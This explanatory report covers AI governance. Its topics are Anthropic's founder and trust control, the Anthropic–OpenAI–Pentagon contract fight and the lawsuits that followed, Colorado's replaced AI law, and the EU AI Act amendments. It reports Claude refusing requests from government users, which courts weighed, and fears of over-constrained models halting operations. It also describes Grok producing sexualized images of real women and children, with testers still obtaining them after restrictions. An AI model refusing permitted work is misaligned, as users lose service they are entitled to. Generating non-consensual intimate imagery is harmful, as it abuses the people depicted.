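Anthropic justifies its seven founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Wise. Supporters can point out that ordinary shareholders would have far less reason to accept an expensive delay. Popular AI accepts that the arrangement could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it lets a small group decide on safety and acceptable uses for years. Control of this kind is also common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

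The main objection has changed over 2026. In June, Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, relayed a warning from Harvard Law School that investors could override the mission. With the Class F share, public investors can't outvote the founders on any matter in the general vote. The remaining worry is that the founders will change their minds, or keep believing that whatever Anthropic does must be good for humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble might not ask the right questions about public benefit. She thinks the real test will come when the benefit becomes costly.

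The wording of the mission won't settle a dispute over whether to pause development. Anthropic's charter commits it to the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who wanted to pause and a director who thought pausing would hand the lead to a careless rival could both cite that commitment, so the outcome depends on who has the final say under the company's structure.

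For now, that is mostly the founders' interpretation. They control three board seats and probably have a veto over a fourth. Elster's remark that people in politics prefer to bind others fits fairly well, since the new share class shifted influence from investors to the founders.

The trust is still a real check, because no founder can remove a trustee or dictate which three directors the trust appoints. Frazier calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and he sees the founders' part in choosing the first trustees as either a safeguard for the mission or a reason to doubt the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, so they might spot a financial scandal sooner than a dangerous training run. The trust will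 matter more over time, because Class T has no expiry date and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

OpenAI's foundation gets richer when OpenAI does, while Anthropic's trustees can't gain financially from their share and so have no financial reason to favor growth. The foundation can choose the whole commercial board. It also has billions to spend on charitable work, and the trustees have no comparable wealth or staff. Trustees who can't profit seem the safer choice for deciding on a halt, though the foundation could replace directors who refused one without anyone's consent.

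Neither company's charter protects it from the pressure of having to pay its bills. Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is about $5.9 billion a month, which Anthropic owes even if its directors decide to delay a model. Suppliers owed that much can put pressure on the company without having votes, although Zinner found no sign that any has done so. The stock sale gave the directors some room, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from it, enough to cover payments at that rate for about 20 months.

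## Limits written into contracts: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A company's charter binds its directors and shareholders but not its customers, so the company needs a customer's agreement to limit what that customer does with its models. A contract ought to hold better than a usage policy because neither side can rewrite it alone and a court can enforce it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to set limits on AI use in contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses of its model even where the law allowed them. OpenAI accepted any lawful use and relied on existing law and its own safety systems to prevent other uses.

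### Two bans that Anthropic couldn't enforce itself

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes the arrangement. The military used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision.

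Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans. Once it delivers a model to the military's systems, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A monitoring program scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. It had no more technical control over the Pentagon's copy than a developer has over a downloaded open-weight model, and only the contract limited the copy's use.

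This caused little trouble for about two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that a general policy with a memo giving the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* by the government procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026).

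Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei exchanged draft clauses with the Pentagon's Emil Michael for three months and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

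On February 24, the same day Anthropic published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If he didn't, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or it might treat the company as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed formal designations under two statutes. No American company had been given the label before.

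### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It has published several clauses, but not the whole contract, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Many people thought the terms were weak. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic, and a boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Sam Altman admitted the deal was "rushed" and looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2 OpenAI published additional language.

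| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms, February | Added in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses outside the usage policy are forbidden | Any lawful purpose is allowed | No change |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with" listed laws | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
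| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Control of the running model | None after delivery | OpenAI runs it in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff | No change |

Anthropic's terms bar the Pentagon from doing two named things, even where the law permits them. The February version of OpenAI's terms mostly requires the Pentagon to follow rules it already had to follow. A breach would give OpenAI grounds to end the contract, but the terms gave people worried about surveillance almost no protection beyond the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

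*All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten post written by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, explains that agencies may generally buy Americans' data from companies and analyze it in bulk. Until recently, the main limit was the cost of having people read millions of messages, which AI removes. The February clauses didn't clearly prevent this kind of analysis. The March amendment goes further by banning deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, which seems to forbid something the law now allows.

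How much the ban covers depends on two pieces of wording. "Consistent with applicable laws" might reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already prohibits. Tillipman leans toward the second reading because the rest of the agreement defines its limits by reference to the law. The word "intentionally" is also open to dispute. If an analyst asks a model to trace a foreign network and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans, the Pentagon could call those profiles incidental.

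OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), won't use the service without a new agreement. That would be a substantial limit, but it isn't in the clauses OpenAI published.

### Can a contract freeze today's law?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow current standards even if the rules changed. If that is right, the contract would remove much of the risk of relying on laws that a later government can rewrite.

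In principle, two parties can fix a rule in their contract by copying its text or citing a version by date. OpenAI's published clauses cite a dated version of one rule, the January 25, 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing such weapons before use. The ban on independently directing weapons cites no dated version of any rule. It applies wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes department policy.

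Suppose that in 2028 a new defense secretary decides that certain drones no longer need human control. Anthropic's terms would still forbid lethal autonomous warfare, because the ban is in the contract itself. Under the wording OpenAI published, the drones would still need testing to the 2023 standard, but the ban would no longer apply to them because it depends on human control being required. The Pentagon may not need a new policy, since the 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate." Astral Codex Ten interprets the directive as already permitting autonomous weapons.

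The surveillance clauses name statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the year is part of the law's name and doesn't obviously exclude later amendments. The contributors also point to the opening clause, which allows "all lawful purposes" without giving a date. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company meant the law as it stood at signing. The contributors and their lawyer considered this a highly unusual way to read a contract.

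Tillipman is more cautious, because outsiders can't judge how the freeze works without the full agreement. An unpublished clause may settle the matter, but OpenAI's claim looks too strong on the published text. Even a freeze that worked perfectly would preserve the gaps in today's law, which were Anthropic's reason for wanting a separate ban on surveillance.

### Who decides what is lawful

While an operation is under way, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide whether it is lawful. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A contractor who disagrees can start a dispute that may take months or years to resolve.

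After the September 11 attacks, lawyers in George W. Bush's Justice Department concluded that the president could authorize mass collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Officials threatened to resign over the program, which later came under court supervision before Congress ended it. Under a contract allowing all lawful uses, an AI supplier that objected would have had to argue that the government's lawyers were wrong, probably without seeing their opinion.

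Words also have special meanings in this field. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, agencies may not set out to gather Americans' messages in bulk, but they can keep messages they pick up "incidentally", for instance by tapping an undersea cable to look for terrorists. They use the word "collecting" only for searching the database afterwards. A director of national intelligence once denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and his denial was arguably true under that definition. A contract clause that bans "domestic surveillance" without defining it could also be read narrowly.

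### Enforcing a contract that few people can read

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it, as with any contract. But termination would come after the forbidden use and would end the permitted uses too. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and may get money at the end. Tillipman notes that these AI deals may be "other transaction" agreements, which are looser and provide only the remedies the parties negotiated. OpenAI hasn't said which type it signed.

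The government may also prevent a supplier from leaving. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. In a February 27 post, Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out.

The people these clauses protect are in an even weaker position. A journalist whose messages an agency feeds to a model in breach of the contract isn't a party to it, has never seen its full text, and probably won't learn of the breach. She keeps her constitutional rights, which don't depend on any contract, but courts have often refused to hear challenges to intelligence surveillance. The clause also shares a weakness with Schelling's bet, because OpenAI and the Pentagon could agree to delete it without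 asking or telling her.

The March amendment shows that the public can sometimes get a clause strengthened without any legal right to it. OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the deal after three days because OpenAI had published part of the text and people disliked it. They could weaken a clause just as quickly, and neither would have much reason to announce it.

### Safety systems in place of promises

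OpenAI's best argument is that its protections don't depend on the contract's clauses alone. It runs the model on cloud servers, controls the safety systems around it, updates the filters itself and has employees with security clearances involved. Anthropic had none of this under its arrangement. A filter that blocks searches of Americans' messages would work before the harm happened, which no lawsuit can do. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal.

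These filters are provider-set behavior, so OpenAI can change them as quickly as it changed GPT-4o's system prompt, and the Pentagon can press it to do so. The contract promises all lawful uses and OpenAI promises to keep its filters, but the published text doesn't settle which promise takes priority when a filter blocks something lawful. Hegseth's memo favors the first promise, since in it he tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Altman told his staff he hoped the government would accept the company's safety systems, even if they annoyed people there, because its models were the best. He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

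OpenAI also argues that a model running in the cloud can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a copy of the model on board. The Astral Codex Ten contributors reply that software in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot does. That seems right for any drone with a working data link.

### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 legislation and covers sensitive military information systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

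| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, San Francisco | § 3252 | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic |
| April 8 | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit | § 4713 | Refusal to pause the designation |
| August 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | § 3252 | Designation unlawful |
| September 25 | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit | § 4713 | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

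Lin's March injunction stopped the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the § 3252 designation. It didn't make the Pentagon buy Claude or keep using it. The government appealed, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In August Lin issued a final ruling in Anthropic's favor on most of the case. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it advance notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the § 3252 designation violated the statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage a system, whereas Anthropic had refused openly in a negotiation.

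The evidence for the designation was thin. The whole analysis was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court the government dropped the claim about disabling Claude, since Anthropic has no access to delivered models. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft that "we are very close here". Lin ruled for the government on one constitutional claim, about the limits of presidential power, and on some claims against agencies that had not taken part or had taken only interim steps.

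The D.C. Circuit read the dispute differently, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, noting that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

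The rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but they are hard to reconcile on whether the government was punishing speech. Both courts also considered Claude's refusals. The example in Lin's order came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

For now, the § 4713 label keeps Claude out of the military's systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling lifted the wider bans, which covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on November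 20 while the request was pending, Morse (2026) expected the judges to agree because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set limits on the military

The government has a serious argument that is separate from its treatment of Anthropic. If a supplier's terms restrict the military more than the law does, a private company run by an unelected executive like Dario Amodei is making military policy that the elected president should make. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

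The practical version of the argument is stronger. Michael testified in writing that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, no commander would want to ask a company for permission during a missile attack. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but does not accept that a critical supplier may keep control over lawful military uses.

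This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit the department could simply stop buying the model. The government answered that this wouldn't be enough, because Claude also reaches the military inside other contractors' products. Lin replied that Michael had not raised that concern in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already cover risky subcontractors. That concern also can't justify Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic, which the government conceded it had no legal authority to impose.

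The democratic argument also supports a larger role for Congress than it has had. If the Astral Codex Ten contributors are right, only Pentagon policy specifically governs autonomous weapons, and officials can rewrite it without a vote. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions, because a contract between a company and a department is made without public debate and doesn't bind the next supplier.

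### Paying for a promise

Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence on this subject that a company meant what it promised. The contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of punitive bans could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic could have avoided all this by agreeing to "all lawful uses", and could have presented that as respect for elected officials.

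The evidence has limits. Lin's injunction came within a month and blocked most of the damage. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, and the publicity brought new users. Anthropic was also still exchanging drafts in March, so outsiders can't tell what compromise it might have signed. But on February 26, Amodei couldn't have counted on a favorable ruling or a boycott of OpenAI.

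The dispute also shows that a powerful party can penalize a company for keeping its promise, which the exit-cost formula left out. In the invented example from the first section, the company gained 40 units by breaking a closely watched promise and lost 51. If the government adds a penalty of 20 for keeping the promise, the gain from breaking it rises to 60, and a company that cares only about the total breaks it. The same penalty wouldn't be enough to make the company break the enforced statute, since it would lose 86 by doing so.

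Other suppliers can make the same calculation, and one with less money than Anthropic would probably have signed. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

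The five questions have different answers for Anthropic's bans, OpenAI's clauses and OpenAI's filters.

| | Anthropic's two bans | OpenAI's clauses | OpenAI's safety systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse it? | Both parties, or the Pentagon by switching supplier | Both parties; the Pentagon alone where a clause depends on its own policy | OpenAI |
| How fast? | Months of talks, then a three-day ultimatum | Three days, judging by the March amendment | Minutes or hours |
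| Who would notice? | People inside the Pentagon and its contractors | The parties; outsiders see only excerpts | OpenAI's staff and military users |
| Who can object, and with what? | Anthropic, by refusing to sign and by suing over the punishment | OpenAI, by terminating | OpenAI's cleared staff, by complaining |
| What does reversal cost? | The Pentagon lost Claude and, so far, one of two lawsuits | Little, unless the change leaks | Little, unless the change leaks |

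Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar clause for its own contracts. It would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A company whose model is trained to refuse a lawful request could then be in breach of the contract.

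## AI laws rewritten before they applied: Colorado and the European Union

In the spring of 2024, within a month of each other, Colorado became the first American state to enact a comprehensive AI law and the European Union adopted its AI Act. Two years later, before the affected duties had applied to any company, Colorado repealed its law and the EU postponed the most demanding part of its own by a year or more. This happened even though undoing a statute takes a legislature and a recorded vote, which should make it safer than a contract clause that lasts only as long as both parties want it.

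### A law its governor signed reluctantly

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical care. It required developers, who build such software, and deployers, who use it, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning results that disfavor people because of characteristics such as race or sex. Deployers also had to run a risk management program and complete impact assessments.

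Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law on May 17, 2024, while complaining that it created a "complex compliance regime". He wanted lawmakers to amend it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The main duties were due to start on February 1, 2026, which gave companies more than 20 months to prepare and opponents the same time to get the law changed.

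Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have to enforce the law, also had doubts. On May 5, 2025, he joined Polis, Denver's mayor and a US senator in signing a letter that asked lawmakers to postpone it, according to Rocky Mountain Voice, a local news site. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that attempts to amend the law failed that spring and again at a special session in August. In August, the legislature agreed only to delay the law's start to June 30, 2026.

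Polis then convened a task force of business and consumer representatives, which worked for about six months and published a replacement in March 2026.

### The order that froze a law nobody had written yet

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, 82 days before the new start date. The filing fee was $405, though the lawyers presumably cost a good deal more. In its complaint, xAI (2026) accused Colorado of trying to embed its preferred views "into the very fabric of AI systems", in violation of the First Amendment. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) sets this beside a New York Times report that Musk had repeatedly intervened to make Grok's answers more right-wing. xAI was objecting to a state doing what its owner does freely. In law that isn't a contradiction, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not companies.

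On April 24 the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge let it in the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows the federal government to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The department argued that Colorado's law would itself cause discrimination. A bank whose software approved fewer loans for one racial group would risk liability, so it would adjust the software until the gap closed, which could mean treating applicants differently by race. The law also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The argument is serious, and no court has ruled on it.

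Three days later, with all parties' agreement, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung temporarily ordered Weiser not to enforce the law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order, which bars Weiser from opening an investigation or case against anyone, not only xAI, for violating SB 24-205. It also covers any law replacing SB 24-205 in the same legislative session, though lawmakers hadn't yet introduced one. It exempts every violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on an injunction request that xAI had not yet made.

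Lawyers disagree about xAI's deadline for that request. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at June 11, 28 days after Polis signed the replacement. Under the other reading, the 28 days start when Weiser adopts final rules, which fits the fact that the docket listed no request as of mid-November. If he adopts them on December 31, xAI could wait until January 28, 2027. If the judge then took 37 days to decide, as a Minnesota judge did in another xAI case, the ruling would come on March 6, and companies could ignore the new law without risk until March 20, 78 days after its official start.

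Chung wrote that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties", a group that includes everyone in Colorado who might be rejected for a job by an automated system. His view was defensible only because the law had not yet taken effect, so these people had no protections under it to lose.

Weiser didn't have to agree to the pause. He had decent reasons, since the legislature was about to replace the law and defending it would have wasted public money. But states that fought xAI have kept their laws in force so far. A federal court refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photos of people into nude ones. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, and asked for an emergency order three days before the ban took effect.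 The judge refused that order and later refused an injunction, partly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

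### Thirteen days from bill to signature

On May 1, 2026, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189 to replace the 2024 law, which Rodriguez had sponsored. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record, shows that the Senate passed the bill 34–1 on May 7 and the House passed it 57–6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the House's amendments on May 12, again 34–1, and Polis signed the bill on May 14, 47 days before the 2024 law's duties would have begun. "It was pretty aggressive," Rodriguez said of his earlier law in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time."

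The public had one weekday to read the bill before the first hearing, on Tuesday, May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses. Twelve supported the bill, ten asked for amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it outright. The supporters included the Colorado Technology Association and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. The state Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports both wanted changes, presumably different ones. Civil rights groups probably judged that a weaker law with a real start date was better than a strong one that the governor disliked and a court had put on hold.

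xAI's lawsuit added pressure to finish replacing the 2024 law but did not start the effort. Industry had objected to the law since 2024, and Governor Polis agreed with much of the criticism. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) shows that his replacement text was public in March, before xAI sued. The suit also led to a frozen enforcement date, which carried over to the new law.

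| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Gone; ordinary antidiscrimination law still applies |
| Risk management program | Required of deployers | Gone |
| Impact assessments | Required of deployers | Gone |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required | Gone; companies keep records for three years |
| Notice that software is helping to decide | Required | Required |
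| Explanation after a bad outcome | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Human review | A right to appeal | A right, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

If an employer's software ranked a woman too low for an interview, she would learn under either law that software was involved, and she could ask for a person to review the decision. The 2024 law would also have required the employer to check whether the software tended to rank women lower. She couldn't discover that herself, because her letter would explain only her own case, and bias shows up only across many decisions. The new law protects only people who have already been turned down and who ask for a review.

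SB 26-189 is firmer in a few respects. The human reviewer must have authority to override the software, look at the relevant evidence and not simply defer to it. A developer and a deployer can't use a contract to shift liability for their own unlawful discrimination. But EPIC objects that many of the industries most likely to use such software are exempt, and neither law lets individuals sue over violations. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

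Business groups are already asking for more time. Weiser has to write detailed rules by January 1, 2027, the day the new law takes effect, and his office published a draft in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules bind nobody until at least a year after they are final. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied, correctly, that such a statement doesn't bind anyone later. Weiser himself leaves office in January because of term limits. Consumer groups face the same uncertainty, and EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules at the October hearing.

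### What Washington can and can't override

Colorado's lawmakers were also working under a threat of preemption. Only Congress, or an agency authorized by Congress, can displace a valid state law. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws, including Colorado's, until 2035. The Senate first softened this into a condition on federal money, then removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. According to EPIC, Colorado Governor Polis publicly supported the moratorium, while state Attorney General Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed it.

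President Trump tried another way in December 2025, with an executive order that criticized Colorado's law by name and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome AI rules. It also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, though the order itself couldn't cancel them. The department's move against Colorado was its first under the order, according to the National Law Review. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) also connects the move to a framework for federal AI legislation that the administration published in March 2026.

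The department argues that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempts it, so a court could accept the argument even if Congress never passed an AI law. The repeal may have left little to argue about, since it removed most of the provisions the department challenged.

In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after the state had repealed it.

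As of December 2026, the main AI bills in Congress had not revived the moratorium's approach. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, described three leading proposals to regulate the most advanced models. None had become law, and none would override stronger state rules. They deal with dangerous frontier models, so they would do little for someone rejected by hiring software. Congress never carried out the threat of preemption, but the threat gave Colorado lawmakers another reason to doubt that their 2024 law would survive.

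### How the EU moved its dates

The AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in August 2025. The strictest duties short of a ban cover "high-risk" systems, including software used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices.

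In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, had to approve it.

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2025 | The Commission makes its proposal | – |
| March 26, 2026 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | 569–45, 23 abstentions |
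| May 7 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a deal | – |
| June 2 | Parliament's committees approve the deal | 93–4, 15 abstentions |
| June 16 | Parliament approves the final text | 423–57, 174 abstentions |
| June 29 | The Council approves it | – |
| July 24 | The EU publishes it in its Official Journal | – |
| July 27 | It enters into force | – |

Amending the AI Act took 250 days, compared with more than three years for the original Act, and ended six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text, delayed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products by 12 months, to August 2, 2028.

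The Commission had wanted high-risk duties to start a set time after it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the two dates above. Parliament and the Council replaced this "stop-the-clock" mechanism with the fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates rule out an earlier start. But companies help write the standards, and the Commission's plan would have given them less reason to finish quickly.

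The delay will also affect which systems are covered after it ends. The Act largely exempts a high-risk system if a unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the duties began, and the exemption lasts until the provider significantly changes the design. Under the old timetable, a company that starts selling a résumé-ranking program in September 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk duties from the first sale. Under the new one, it can keep selling the same program to private employers well into the 2030s without meeting them. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) How long the exemption lasts may depend largely on who decides whether an update is "significant".

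Other duties got lighter too. Companies now only have to take measures that help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write similar requirements into the machinery rules instead.

### The Grok image scandal

The same regulation contains a ban that the Commission hadn't proposed. In late December 2025, a month after the Commission published its plan, X users found that Grok would edit photographs that other people had posted. Thousands asked it to undress the women in them, and some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

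X first responded by limiting image requests to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. The British prime minister's office said this turned the abuse into a premium service. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users. It also promised to stop users from generating such images in places where that is illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still often get sexualized images of people, even after telling it that the people hadn't agreed.

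Parliament added its ban in March, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* ties it directly to the Grok scandal. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, nearly 11 months after X imposed its own restriction.

| | X's restriction | The EU's ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Edits putting real people in revealing clothing, bikinis included | Realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material |
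| Whom it binds | X | Every provider on the EU market, and organizations that use AI for this purpose |
| Safeguards | Whatever X chooses | "Reasonable and adequate" measures that reliably prevent the images and correct reported misuse |
| Who can loosen it | X, in minutes | The Commission, Parliament and Council together |
| Penalty for dropping it | Bad publicity | Up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

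A provider breaks the ban if it makes a system for producing such images, or if the images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of how its system works and its safeguards are inadequate. The regulation's introduction gives examples of safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training and filters, but doesn't prescribe any. It measures safeguards against the current state of the art, so they must improve as methods do. This standard avoids some of the rigidity that makes people wary of writing AI rules into law.

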